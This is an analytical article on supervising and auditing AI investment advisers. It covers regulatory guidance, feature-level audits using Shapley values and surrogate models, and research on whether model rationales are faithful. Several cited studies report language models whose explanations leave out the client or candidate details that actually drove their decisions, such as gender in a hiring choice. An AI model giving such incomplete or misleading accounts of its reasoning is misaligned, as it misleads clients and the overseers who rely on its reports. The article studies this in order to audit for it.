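The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokers, has addressed this through guidance. Its Regulatory Notice 24-09, issued in June 2024, reminded brokers that its existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. In its annual oversight report for 2026, FINRA suggested that firms store logs of prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when. It also warned that the many steps an AI agent takes can make an outcome difficult to trace or explain. The oversight report creates no new legal duties, so a broker that keeps no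 hidden prompts has ignored a recommendation but has not necessarily broken a rule.

In May 2026 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's securities regulators, published a toolkit for supervising AI in capital markets. The toolkit is non-binding and covers the full life of an AI system, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026).

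According to a bulletin on the legal site Mondaq, a supervisor could use the toolkit to judge an AI system's risk by considering how complex the system is, whether a human would catch an error before it did harm, and how badly clients or markets could suffer. The areas to examine include suitability and record-keeping. IOSCO also distinguishes systems that act only if a human approves from systems that act unless a human objects. With the second kind, there may be no human decision to document.

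IOSCO's next project will examine how firms handle governance, disclosure and record-keeping for AI, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026). Legal 500 reports that the UK FCA's rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. To report a near miss, a firm would need records good enough to recognise it.

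### How many firms these duties affect

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published in October 2026, reports the fourth survey of UK financial firms by the Bank and the FCA. Of the 196 respondents, 86% used AI, compared with 75% of 118 respondents in the 2024 edition. The mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed between the surveys, so the rise of 11 percentage points does not measure how many firms adopted AI in between. The results also do not represent the whole sector.

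Most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Of these firms, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. Most agents supported decisions that humans made and carried out. Generative AI made up 56% of the AI systems firms reported, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The survey covers uses ranging from coding assistants to customer communications, so these figures do not show how many firms use AI to give investment advice.

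The survey's findings on outside suppliers are more worrying for anyone checking an AI adviser's reasons. Third parties supplied 53% of the systems that firms considered highly material. For those systems, 81% of firms relied on vendor assurance and contracts, and monitoring after launch was less common than checks on data risks before it. A vendor can vouch for its model's general performance, but it cannot know how the model will respond to a particular firm's instructions, product menu and clients unless someone tests that combination. Lewis Silkin reports that firms are increasingly negotiating for audit rights and information about how models behave, which would make such tests easier.

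### Is it enough to test outcomes?

Some firms want to rely less on understanding how a model reaches its answers. In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers. According to its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants said their traditional way of validating models, which emphasised how a model maps inputs to outputs, would not be sustainable as generative AI spread. Participants thought this approach was no longer tenable or fully effective for increasingly complex models. Several wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring outcomes and setting limits on them.

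There is a good case for judging an AI adviser by its recommendations, because the portfolio clients get is what helps or harms them. A firm could run several hundred invented clients through the adviser and have experts judge whether each recommendation is suitable. This test covers the whole deployed adviser, works on a rented model, and can be repeated whenever the provider changes the model. A firm that spent the same money studying the model's internals might learn less about whether its clients were getting decent advice.

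The opposing argument is that advice is suitable because it fits facts about a particular client, so a firm that doesn't know whether its adviser used those facts may have given suitable advice only by luck. IOSCO also points out that complex or hard-to-interpret systems can make it difficult to diagnose the root causes of an incident. If a client complains about the 28%, evidence that the adviser usually gives suitable advice won't establish what happened in that client's case.

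Suppose a firm tests an AI adviser on 500 invented clients, and its experts approve the advice for 490 of them. The adviser responds only to the risk question and ignores the retirement date. It still scores 98%, because nearly all the test clients near retirement are also cautious. In the ten failures, it recommends too few shares to cautious young clients and too many to bold clients near retirement. If the pass mark is 95%, the firm launches an adviser that ignores one of the most important facts about its clients.

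Better outcome testing could catch this. The firm could change only the retirement date in a cautious client's profile and check whether the recommendation changes. This needs no access to the model's internals. The roundtable participants' phrase "how inputs mapped to outputs" conflates tracing the model's computation with measuring how its answers respond to changes in the input. Tracing the computation may well be impractical for a bank that rents its model, but the bank can measure the responses through ordinary testing with carefully chosen cases.

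So a firm needs to know which client facts affect its recommendations, even if it doesn't understand the computation. If it tests only whether advice is acceptable on average, it has little basis for telling a particular client that the recommendation depended on their retirement date. Even if every portfolio in the test was suitable, the firm hasn't checked that reason unless it varied the retirement date. This matters most in the EU, where the firm has to give its reasons in writing.

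## Which client details move the recommendation?

A *feature-level audit* measures how far each feature, meaning a client detail such as age or the answer to the risk question, moves the recommendation. The auditor invents clients, varies their details and runs them through the adviser. The auditor doesn't need access to the model's internals.

### Running the audit

The auditor first chooses which client features to vary. Most come from the intake form, and the suitability rules may suggest others, such as the client's ability to bear losses. A few features that shouldn't matter are also worth adding, because the audit can detect a feature's effect only by varying that feature. Each feature needs a range wide enough for an effect to show.

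The auditor also needs a number to measure, such as the percentage of savings in shares. If the adviser replies in prose, the auditor has to convert the reply into figures. Choukhmane and colleagues used a second language model for this, which is practical for thousands of replies. However, any mistake by the second model looks like a change in the advice.

In a firm's real client files, age, wealth and investment horizon are correlated, so the auditor can't tell which of them the adviser responds to. The auditor can avoid this problem by inventing client profiles in which these details vary independently, so that a 30-year-old is as likely as a 60-year-old to need the money soon.

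The auditor then submits each profile where a real client would enter their answers, and keeps everything else in the system fixed. Typing the profile straight into the model's prompt would skip the interview, so the audit would miss any distortion it introduces. The auditor also runs some profiles several times to measure how much the recommendation varies when the profile stays the same.

Cost is rarely an obstacle to this kind of audit. For *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), Bakshi, Bose and colleagues sent 77,014 requests to seven recent models for about $161. A deployed adviser that retrieves documents and calls tools would cost more per run, but a bank should still be able to afford to test a thousand profiles.

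How the auditor estimates the effects depends on how the profiles varied.

### Changing one detail at a time

The simplest design changes one detail about a client and keeps the rest the same. Bakshi and colleagues submitted each of 100 real households from a US survey of family finances eleven times, once for every answer from 0 to 10 on a question about willingness to take financial risk. The recommended allocation to shares rose by 5.3 to 7.8 percentage points for each step on the scale, depending on the model. A client who answered 10 got 48 to 72 points more in shares than the same client answering 0. Since the other facts stayed the same, the risk answer must have caused the rise.

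The experiment also shows where this design can mislead. When the answer was 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no shares for any of the 100 households, whatever their age or wealth. An auditor who tested the effect of age only on clients like these would find none. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one detail depends on the value of another.

An effect can also look large because of the client chosen as the starting point. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) had GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 choose among portfolios with 30%, 60% and 90% in shares. To illustrate the size of the effects, it used a 45-year-old client deliberately picked to be near the boundary between two portfolios. Changing this client's age to 28 raised the estimated chance of choosing the 90% portfolio by about 19 percentage points for Gemini and 5 for GPT 5.5.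 The same change might have no effect for a client far from any boundary.

### Dividing the change between two details

Suppose an auditor compares the example client, who is cautious and retires in four years, with a neutral baseline client who gave the middle answer to the risk question and retires in fourteen years. The audit needs four cases. The figures here are invented, and each stands for the average of repeated runs.

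| Risk answer | Retirement | Recommended shareholding |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | In fourteen years | 50% |
| Cautious | In fourteen years | 30% |
| Neutral | In four years | 45% |
| Cautious | In four years | 28% |

Together, the cautious answer and the short horizon lower the figure by 22 points. Added separately to the baseline, the cautious answer lowers it by 20 points and the short horizon by 5, a total of 25. If we start from the actual client instead and reset one detail at a time to its neutral value, the figure rises by 17 points for the cautious answer and 2 for the short horizon, a total of 19. Neither total equals 22 because the details overlap, and the short horizon lowers the figure by less when the client is already cautious.

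The *Shapley value* is a way of dividing the 22 points that takes both starting points into account. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 for sharing a group's winnings among its members. It adds the details one after another, in every possible order, and averages the change that each one makes. With two details there are only two orders:

- If the risk answer comes first, it moves the figure from 50% to 30%, and the horizon then moves it from 30% to 28%.
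- If the horizon comes first, it moves the figure from 50% to 45%, and the risk answer then moves it from 45% to 28%.

The Shapley value is therefore (−20 − 17) / 2 = −18.5 points for the risk answer and (−5 − 2) / 2 = −3.5 points for the horizon, which add up to the total change of −22 points. The retirement date was the only reason the client was given, but it accounts for about 16% of the change. The cautious risk answer accounts for the other 84%.

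For *n* details, the Shapley value of detail *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S + i) − v(S) ]

*S* is any set of details other than *i*, |S| is the number of details in it, and v(S) is the recommended shareholding when those details take the client's values and the rest stay at the baseline. The sum covers every such set. The fraction in the first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the details in *S* come before *i*.

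An exact calculation requires testing every combination of details, which means 1,024 cases for ten details, before any repeats. Auditors usually test a random sample of the orders in which details can be added, or calculate the values on a simpler, much faster model that approximates the adviser.

The division is partly a convention. The cautious answer and the short horizon overlap by three points, and the formula gives each of them half of that overlap. This is a fair split, but no experiment could show that it is the true one.

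The baseline matters more. If the auditor had compared the client with someone who also retires in four years, the horizon's Shapley value would be zero, and the risk answer would account for the whole drop from 45% to 28%. A Shapley value means little unless the auditor states the baseline. The auditor also needs to define "neutral", since leaving the risk question blank is different from giving the middle answer, because a blank makes the model use its own default risk tolerance.

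Noise can also hide a small effect. When Bakshi and colleagues sent the same prompt twice, the two recommendations differed by 0.6 points on average for the steadiest model and 4.2 for the least steady. An auditor could detect an effect of 3.5 points in a few runs of the steadiest model, but would have to average many runs of the least steady one to confirm it.

### Varying everything at once

A Shapley value explains one client's recommendation. To learn what matters across all clients, the auditor needs a large set of profiles that covers many combinations of attributes, but testing every combination soon becomes impractical. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* uses nine attributes that could make 17,496 different clients, so the researchers drew 1,000 of them in a way that kept the attributes almost unrelated.

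*Latin hypercube sampling* is another way to choose the profiles. To make 1,000 profiles, the auditor divides each feature's range into 1,000 equal slices and takes one value from each slice. The auditor then shuffles each feature's list of values separately and gives each profile one value from each list. Shuffling breaks the links between features, and slicing covers every part of each range, whereas simple random draws would leave gaps and clusters.

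Varying client details independently creates some very unlikely clients, such as a 75-year-old with an investment horizon of more than 30 years, or someone who earns $15,000 and has $8 million in savings. The adviser's response to such people may not carry over to real clients. Bakshi and colleagues kept their profiles believable by using the facts of real households, but they varied only the risk answer, so their design can't show whether it matters more than age or wealth. A firm could drop the absurd combinations and accept that some features will be slightly correlated.

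Once the adviser has made a recommendation for each of the 1,000 profiles, the auditor fits a *surrogate model*, a simple model that predicts the adviser's recommendation from the client's details. It might be a formula that adds a fixed number of points for each year of age, or a set of decision trees. The auditor can then see which details the surrogate's predictions depend on.

A surrogate is informative only if it predicts well. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in the recommendations that the surrogate explains. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The auditor should calculate R² on profiles kept out of the fitting, since a flexible surrogate can memorise the profiles it was fitted to. A low R² may mean that the adviser gives noisy answers, responds to something the auditor didn't record, or combines the details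 in a way too complicated for the surrogate to capture. In each case, the surrogate's ranking of the details is unreliable.

### One dominant detail in four GPT models

*One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) used this method on GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 (the full model, Mini and Nano). Ross and Lo built 1,000 client profiles by Latin hypercube sampling, varying age, income, savings, debt, number of dependants, risk tolerance, investment experience, investment timeline, education and marital status. The numerical features were nearly uncorrelated, with no correlation above 0.07. Each model divided each client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts and Treasury bonds to index funds, gold and cryptocurrency.

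Ross and Lo grouped the products into seven asset classes and fitted a surrogate to each. They tried two kinds: a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and ridge regression, a weighted sum that discourages extreme weights. They kept whichever predicted better on held-out profiles. Each feature then received a share *s* of the surrogate's total importance, and they calculated the feature concentration (FC) by squaring the shares and adding them up:

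FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

FC ranges from 1/*k*, when all *k* features matter equally, to 1, when only one feature matters. Shares of 80%, 10% and 10% give 0.66. Competition regulators use the same formula to measure how far a few companies dominate a market.

Ross and Lo use the term *heuristic collapse* for a decision that should depend on many facts but mostly depends on one or two. They diagnose it when R² and FC are both high. A high R² with a low FC suggests that the model draws on many details. They warn against reading much into FC when R² is low.

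GPT-4o's share recommendations fit the diagnosis. The surrogate's R² was 0.882 and its FC was 0.780. Risk tolerance had 88.2% of the importance. Squaring that proportion gives about 0.778, so this one feature produced nearly all of the FC. The table gives the most important feature for each asset class without web search, and that feature's percentage of the importance. A dash means that Ross and Lo report no top feature.

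| Asset class | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equities | Risk tolerance, 88.2% | Risk tolerance, 55.3% | Risk tolerance, 53.5% | Risk tolerance, 68.9% |
| Fixed income | Risk tolerance, 74.4% | Risk tolerance, 51.9% | Risk tolerance, 38.9% | Risk tolerance, 57.6% |
| Cash and savings | Risk tolerance, 82.4% | Liquid assets, 29.8% | Risk tolerance, 22.9% | Risk tolerance, 36.5% |
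| Tax-advantaged accounts | Education goal, 83.8% | Education goal, 72.5% | Education goal, 70.2% | Education goal, 44.7% |
| Real estate | Risk tolerance, 51.6% | Risk tolerance, 32.5% | Risk tolerance, 21.9% | Risk tolerance, 60.0% |
| Alternatives | Risk tolerance, 37.3% | Liquid assets, 21.5% | – | – |
| Target-date funds | Risk tolerance, 26.1% | Retirement goal, 20.0% | Retirement goal, 37.9% | Risk tolerance, 17.5% |

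Risk tolerance was the main driver of the equity recommendation in all four models, but its influence was much weaker in the GPT-5.4 family. An earlier version of *One Size Fits None* covered only GPT-4o and concluded that language models "act as decision trees". That description suits GPT-4o better than the full GPT-5.4, which relied on a wider range of client details.

Tax-advantaged accounts are the exception. In every model, whether the client was saving for education mattered most for these accounts. A sensible adviser would also focus on this, because the menu included a 529 plan, a US account for education costs. GPT-4o's FC for these accounts was 0.704, almost as high as for equities. A high concentration score therefore isn't a fault in itself, and someone has to judge whether the most influential detail should matter that much.

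The paper's list of ten profile dimensions doesn't include the education goal or liquid assets, so it is unclear whether they varied independently of the other details. Their shares are therefore a little less certain than the share for risk tolerance.

Ross and Lo also measured how similar each model's portfolios were across clients, on a scale where 1 means identical. GPT-4o's portfolios varied the most, with an average similarity of 0.26, against 0.33 to 0.38 for the GPT-5.4 models. But GPT-4o also relied most heavily on one detail. A firm that checks for personalisation by confirming that different clients get different portfolios would still have rated it best.

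Without web search, 89% to 100% of the recommended percentages were multiples of five, so a detail with a slight influence might leave most clients at 30% and push a few to 35%. An auditor who tested that detail on one client would probably see no change, but averaging over several hundred clients could reveal the effect.

### Web search has an uneven effect

Ross and Lo then repeated the experiment with web search. The model never searched when search was only available, and searched for just 0.7% of profiles when encouraged to, so they made searching compulsory.

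For GPT-4o, search reduced FC by 65% for cash and savings and by 45% for tax-advantaged accounts, but hardly changed it for fixed income. For equities, the paper reports a 16% rise in concentration, but its table shows risk tolerance's share falling from 88.2% to 80.8%. These results conflict because with a top share of 80.8%, FC could be at most about 0.69, below the 0.780 without search. The effect on GPT-4o's equity recommendations is therefore uncertain.

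The changes were smaller in the GPT-5.4 family. Risk tolerance's share for equities fell from 55.3% to 51.1% in the full model and rose from 53.5% to 62.5% in Mini.

Search made portfolios more diversified in all four models. In the GPT-5.4 family, it also made portfolios more alike across clients, perhaps because every search returned the same interest rates and market news. Two other language models acting as judges generally preferred the rationales that the full GPT-5.4 wrote with search, even though its portfolios became less tailored.

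A firm therefore can't assume that results from auditing a model without its tools hold for the system its clients use. These shares can also go out of date quickly, since they differ greatly between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, and OpenAI has since released newer models.

### Other models give details different weights

*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* examines newer models more broadly. The researchers submitted each of their 1,000 profiles five times. Between 83% and 92% of profiles, depending on the model, got the same portfolio every time, so most of the variation came from the client details. The researchers then fitted a statistical model of the choice among the three portfolios and measured how much worse it fit when they left out each attribute in turn.

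Risk tolerance and time horizon were by far the strongest drivers in all three models. Ross and Lo's result was more extreme, with the horizon usually a minor factor. The two studies used different models, menus and statistics, so it is hard to tell which of these explains the difference. Still, the difference counts against treating the dominance of one detail as a fixed property of language models.

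Some details also affected the models' recommendations differently. GPT 5.5 and Gemini recommended much safer portfolios for a client saving for education than for one saving for retirement, while Claude's odds of recommending a riskier portfolio were almost three times as high for education. Raising the client's income from $50,000 to $300,000 multiplied the odds of a riskier portfolio by 10 for GPT 5.5 and by 2.8 for Claude. If a firm switched models but kept the same intake form, the same answer could move the advice in the opposite direction.

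Age may matter more when clients describe themselves in their own words. For the free-text requests that Choukhmane and colleagues collected, the shareholding GPT-5.2 recommended declined with age after 45. Such requests do not have to include a risk category, so the model may have to infer more from the client's circumstances.

An audit can also show that a detail has no effect on the recommendation, even if the model's explanation mentions it. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* put the same portfolio problem to leading models in 21 countries, using each country's language. The advice was nearly the same everywhere, although the explanations mentioned local conditions. The models also failed to account for the household's balance sheet (what it owned and owed), even when the prompt stated it.

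### Is a strong response to risk tolerance a fault?

Some researchers think an adviser should respond strongly to risk tolerance. Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich (2023) found that GPT-4's portfolios were "rather insensitive to the investment horizon", but that their past performance was comparable to that of a professionally managed benchmark. With Meiler, they later tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles. Ross and Lo report that this 2025 study found the same dependence on stated risk tolerance and treated it as broadly appropriate under modern portfolio theory.

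The theory gives risk tolerance a central place. In a simple textbook version, the right share of savings to hold in risky assets is the expected extra return divided by the product of the investor's risk aversion and the variance of returns. Suppose shares are expected to earn 4 percentage points a year more than cash, with a volatility of 20%, which makes the variance 0.04. An investor with a risk aversion of 2 should hold 50% in shares, and one with a risk aversion of 4 should hold 25%. The formula doesn't include age or horizon, so an adviser that followed it would look like a severe case of heuristic collapse.

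But the formula leaves out wages, debts and bills due on a particular date, all of which affect how much loss a real client can absorb. Ross and Lo point out that suitability covers the capacity to take risk as well as the willingness, and that the models' recommendations depended almost entirely on willingness. They claim only that a single input shouldn't approximate the right rule well, whatever that rule is, so their argument doesn't depend on knowing the correct portfolio for anyone. A questionnaire answer is also a poor substitute for the risk aversion in the formula, since people often answer differently when asked again.

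Ross and Lo have the better argument about the legal standard, but a concentration score can't establish that a firm has breached it. In many cases a client's willingness and capacity to take risk support the same recommendation, so it makes little difference which one the adviser follows. The concern is clients for whom they conflict, such as someone who picks the boldest answer but needs the money for a house deposit in two years. If the adviser recommends 90% in shares to that client, the firm has a problem regardless of FC. An auditor can test such cases directly with a few dozen profiles.

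### How human advisers compare

Human advisers are the obvious comparison, and researchers have studied them in much the same way. *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* (Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2015 experiment with 424 independent financial advisers in Germany and 450 members of the public who had passed a short test of financial knowledge. Each participant saw five invented clients, described by 14 characteristics, and chose how much of each client's retirement savings to put into risky assets. An algorithm selected the clients from two million random profiles to separate the effects of these characteristics as clearly as possible.

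Both the professionals and the public recommended more risk for clients with higher incomes, more wealth or less debt, and less for older clients, risk-averse clients and stock-market novices. The professionals responded more strongly to age and risk tolerance. The amount to be invested had no effect on the professionals' recommendations, although 64% of them had marked it as relevant, so human advisers can also be wrong about what influences their advice.

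In 2026 the same four researchers extended the comparison to a language model. Bakshi and colleagues report that the model's advice responded about three times as strongly to declared risk tolerance as advice from human advisers, professional or lay. Choukhmane and colleagues describe the same finding and add that the language models' recommendations varied considerably at random.

A threefold difference doesn't show which side is closer to right. Human advice depends heavily on the adviser. Rumpf and colleagues found that advisers who took more risk with their own money recommended more to others. They also cite Canadian research in which differences between advisers explained one and a half times as much of the variation in portfolios as all client characteristics combined. Advisers who respond weakly to risk tolerance could be paying careful attention to everything else, or they could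 be giving most clients whatever they themselves like.

Another comparison seems to suggest the opposite. In *Financial advice behavior*, Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) asked 190 private-banking advisers, ChatGPT and Gemini to choose among seven portfolios, ranked by risk, for ten invented wealthy clients. The models chose safer portfolios than the advisers did, and their choices varied less. According to King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), most of the AI set-ups responded less than the human advisers to differences in clients' circumstances, though some newer models recommended more risk than the humans did.

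The two findings can both be true. The King's researchers described each client's life and finances and left the adviser to judge the client's attitude to risk, whereas Rumpf and colleagues measured the response to a stated risk tolerance. A model might respond strongly to a stated risk tolerance but only weakly to circumstances from which it has to infer one. If so, adding or removing one question on a firm's intake form could change how the adviser uses the client's other details.

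### What a feature-level audit can miss

The importance scores in these studies measure different things. In Ross and Lo's random forests, a feature's share reflects how much the trees' errors shrink when they split clients by that feature. In their ridge regressions, it reflects the size of the feature's weight. They chose one of the two models for each asset class, so 50% for one class may not mean the same as 50% for another. The tests in *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* measure the strength of the evidence that an attribute matters, which grows with the number of profiles even if the effect stays the same size. Effects in percentage points of shareholding are much more useful than any of these scores to a firm that has to explain a recommendation of 28% to a client.

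A client detail's measured importance also depends on which clients are in the test. Ross and Lo spread their profiles evenly from conservative to aggressive, so risk tolerance could account for much of the variation in recommendations. If a private bank with nearly all cautious clients used the same adviser, the recommendations would vary mostly for other reasons, and an audit of the bank's real clients might rank risk tolerance low even though the adviser had not changed.

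Average importance scores are little help in explaining one client's recommendation. Even if risk tolerance has 88.2% of the importance across 1,000 clients, some of them may have got their figure mainly because of debt or a short horizon. A surrogate that predicts well overall can also be badly wrong about unusual clients, who are often the ones who complain. To explain one client's 28%, the auditor has to vary that client's own details, as in the four-case example.

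The hardest problem for an audit is a driver that nobody thought to vary. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* describes an experiment in which cues with no bearing on an investment's payoff changed the models' recommendations. An ordinary list of client features would not include such cues. Few intake forms cover worries about the economy either, though these worries lowered the shareholdings in the study by Choukhmane and colleagues.

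If every test profile uses the same layout and leaves out the same things, a surrogate can have a high R² on those profiles and still fail on real clients, who ramble, worry about the news and mention relatives. Reading a sample of real conversations will suggest details that the first list missed. The auditor can then add them to the profiles and run the audit again.

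## Does the explanation name the details that moved the recommendation?

A feature-level audit measures the effect of each client detail, so the auditor can compare those effects with the rationales. The example client's rationale named a real driver, the retirement date, but left out the main one, the cautious risk answer.

An auditor can check a single explanation by hand against the details that moved the recommendation, but needs a score to judge an adviser across hundreds of clients. Researchers have developed three kinds. The first compares the stated reasons with the measured effects of each detail. The second identifies influential details that the explanations rarely mention. The third tests whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model would decide in a similar case.

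### Do the stated and measured effects agree?

The auditor first records which details each rationale gives as reasons, their order, and the direction in which each supposedly moves the recommendation. For example, "Because you retire in four years" cites the retirement date and implies that a later date would raise the recommended allocation to shares. The auditor then checks whether each detail's measured effect runs in the implied direction, and whether the details cited first have the largest effects.

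*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) compared the direction of each numerical feature's measured effect with the direction the model expected, using three financial datasets. Four small open models estimated whether Polish companies would go bankrupt, whether borrowers would repay their loans, and whether finance workers in Hong Kong would let their licences lapse. The researchers computed Shapley values for 250 cases from each dataset and classed each feature's effect as positive, negative or neutral. Separately, they asked the model which of these effects it expected, either as a bare label or with a brief explanation. Random guessing would agree with the measurement 33% of the time.

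| Model | Agreement, label only | Agreement, label with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

The researchers suspect that the models judged features by their names, so that anything containing "cash" or "profit" sounded good.

These figures are weak evidence about rationales, even though they look terrible. The prompt named one feature and asked what impact it would have "on the classification task", without including a particular company or borrower, or any prediction the model had made. The model was therefore describing what causes bankruptcy in general, and its answer could be correct even if it ignored that feature in its own predictions. "Positive" is also ambiguous, since a model might take it to mean that the feature is useful. The models were barely better than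 chance at some of the tasks. The study does show that a firm shouldn't ask its adviser "how does age affect your recommendations?" and treat the answer as a measurement.

The computation took about 110,000 model calls for each combination of model and dataset, or 1.32 million in all. The researchers see this as an obstacle to auditing at scale, but it may be a smaller one for a firm that uses a cheap commercial model. At the price per request that Bakshi and colleagues paid, 110,000 calls would cost about $230.

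A better comparison uses the explanations a model gives with its own answers. In an example from *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited age, traits and skills but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, the model chose the other candidate, who was now the woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

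Matton and colleagues had a second language model list the concepts in each question and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They collected 50 answers to each version. For each concept, they measured how much the edit shifted the answers and how often the explanations cited the concept as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measures. It is 1 if citations rise exactly in line with effects, and 0 if they are unrelated.

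On 30 questions designed to expose social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. These scores are imprecise because there were so few questions, and GPT-4o's true medical score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.65.

On the social questions, the two GPT models nearly always cited what the people were doing and almost never cited who they were, regardless of how much either had affected the answer. In one medical case, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned the vital signs, which had less than a quarter of the effect. An AI financial adviser could easily do the same, citing every client's retirement date because rationales normally include it.

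The method depends on edits that change only the intended detail, and the second model sometimes made bad ones. One edit meant to swap two people's races also swapped their genders. Auditors mostly avoid this problem when they change a field on an intake form, but not when they rewrite a client's free-text message. Matton and colleagues also found that the method sometimes fails when concepts are closely related, as age and retirement date are.

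### Necessary and sufficient reasons

The closest of these experiments to investment advice comes from researchers at the US bank BNY. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, had models match 100 invented clients with one of 13 human financial advisers. Each client had 18 details, and the model had to name the three that most influenced its choice. The researchers then gave every detail two scores, based on three runs each:

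- The *necessity* score is the proportion of runs in which the match changes when that detail changes to a very different value.
- The *sufficiency* score is the proportion of runs in which the match stays the same when the model sees that detail and the other 17 read "unknown".

They tested eight models, counting GPT-5.4 at four reasoning settings as four models. The order in which a model listed its three reasons had an average correlation of about 0.35 with either score. In about 58% of responses, at least one uncited detail scored higher than the weakest of the three cited ones. The strongest uncited detail changed the match in 70% of runs on average, compared with 73% for the first cited detail, 58% for the second and 48% for the third.

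The 58% probably overstates the problem. It comes from comparing the best of 15 uncited details with the worst of three cited ones, and with only three runs each, one of the 15 will sometimes score higher by chance. The necessity score also doesn't subtract the noise floor, so a match that would have changed anyway counts as an effect. However, the test also helped the models. The prompt told them to consider whether changing each detail would change the outcome and gave them a fixed list of names to choose from, which an adviser writing an ordinary rationale wouldn't have.

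Across all 100 clients, the details that the models cited most often tended to have the largest effects, with a correlation of 0.90. Financial goals, age and investible assets ranked high on both. The models' explanations seem to be accurate about what generally matters in their decisions, but much less accurate about what mattered for a particular client. This is awkward for a firm, because the client wants to know about their own case.

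With more reasoning, GPT-5.4 was less likely to leave out a detail with a higher sufficiency score than one it cited. This happened in 76% of responses without reasoning and 40% at the highest reasoning setting. The order of the cited details didn't improve as steadily.

The fixed list of names makes it easier for an auditor to compare reasons between runs. When the models described their reasons in their own words, 93% of the listed reasons changed on a repeat run, compared with 24% using fixed names. Much of that difference was paraphrase, which an auditor would have to separate from real changes in the reasons. A firm could have its AI adviser attach standard reason codes to each rationale. But Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Plausible to Actionable* that asking a model to explain itself may influence the decision, so the firm should test the adviser with the same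 request for reasons that it uses with clients.

### When either reason would have been enough

Necessity tests give misleading results when either of two details about a client is enough to justify the recommendation. The adviser described earlier recommends 28% in shares to anyone who is cautious or close to retirement. For a client who is both, each detail has a necessity score of zero. A rationale that cites either one would fail the test, although each is a good reason for the 28%.

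The sufficiency test gives the opposite result. If the auditor keeps the cautious answer and resets the retirement date to fourteen years away, the figure stays at 28%. It also stays at 28% if the auditor keeps the retirement date and resets the cautious answer, so each detail scores 1. Shapley values also detect the effect. If the adviser recommends 50% for clients with neither detail, whichever detail is added first lowers the figure by 22 points and the second doesn't change it, which averages to 11 points each. A necessity score of zero with a high sufficiency score therefore suggests that the auditor should change several details together. With ten details, testing every pair adds 45 cases per client.

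*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) shows how a true but incomplete explanation can harm someone who relies on it. A family applies for US public housing with savings above the limit and a home it could live in. Either fact disqualifies the family. When prompted to explain the refusal, Google's Gemma 4 12B gives the correct reason that the family's assets exceed the limit. If the family reduces its assets and reapplies, it will be refused again because it still owns the home.

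Arunkumar V tested 20 models on seven sets of rules for access to computer systems and eligibility for public benefits. Written rules made each decision and the model only explained it, so Arunkumar V could calculate exactly whether changing the cited facts could reverse a refusal. When several rules applied, whether an explanation was correct barely predicted whether it would help the applicant. Asking for every applicable rule raised the success rate of 14 open models by 14 to 61 percentage points, but most of the smaller ones also cited more irrelevant facts.

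The study also had language models grade the explanations. Three graders gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 when asked whether the reasons were correct, and these ratings barely distinguished useful explanations from useless ones. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best grader, GPT-6 Luna, distinguished them almost perfectly, while the weakest did only moderately well. A grader can work out the answer to this second question from written rules, but a language-model adviser has no such rules, so an auditor has to change the details and run the adviser again.

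For the client with two sufficient reasons, a faithful rationale would be something like "your cautious answer and your retirement date would each have led to 28%".

### Searching for drivers that the reasoning leaves out

All these comparisons cover only details that the auditor thought to measure. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for others. They define an "unverbalized bias" as a factor that systematically shifts a model's decisions but is rarely cited as a justification in its reasoning. They use "bias" for any systematic effect, fair or unfair, so an "unverbalized bias" is much the same as an unmentioned driver.

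To start the search, a language model reads 30 sample cases and proposes factors that might affect the decision, without seeing the tested model's answers. For each factor, it writes instructions for adding the factor to a case and for removing it, and the system follows these instructions to produce counterfactual pairs. Another model discards factors whose edits also change something else. The tested model then decides both versions of each case. Each factor is first tested on a small sample of cases, which grows if the factor still looks promising.

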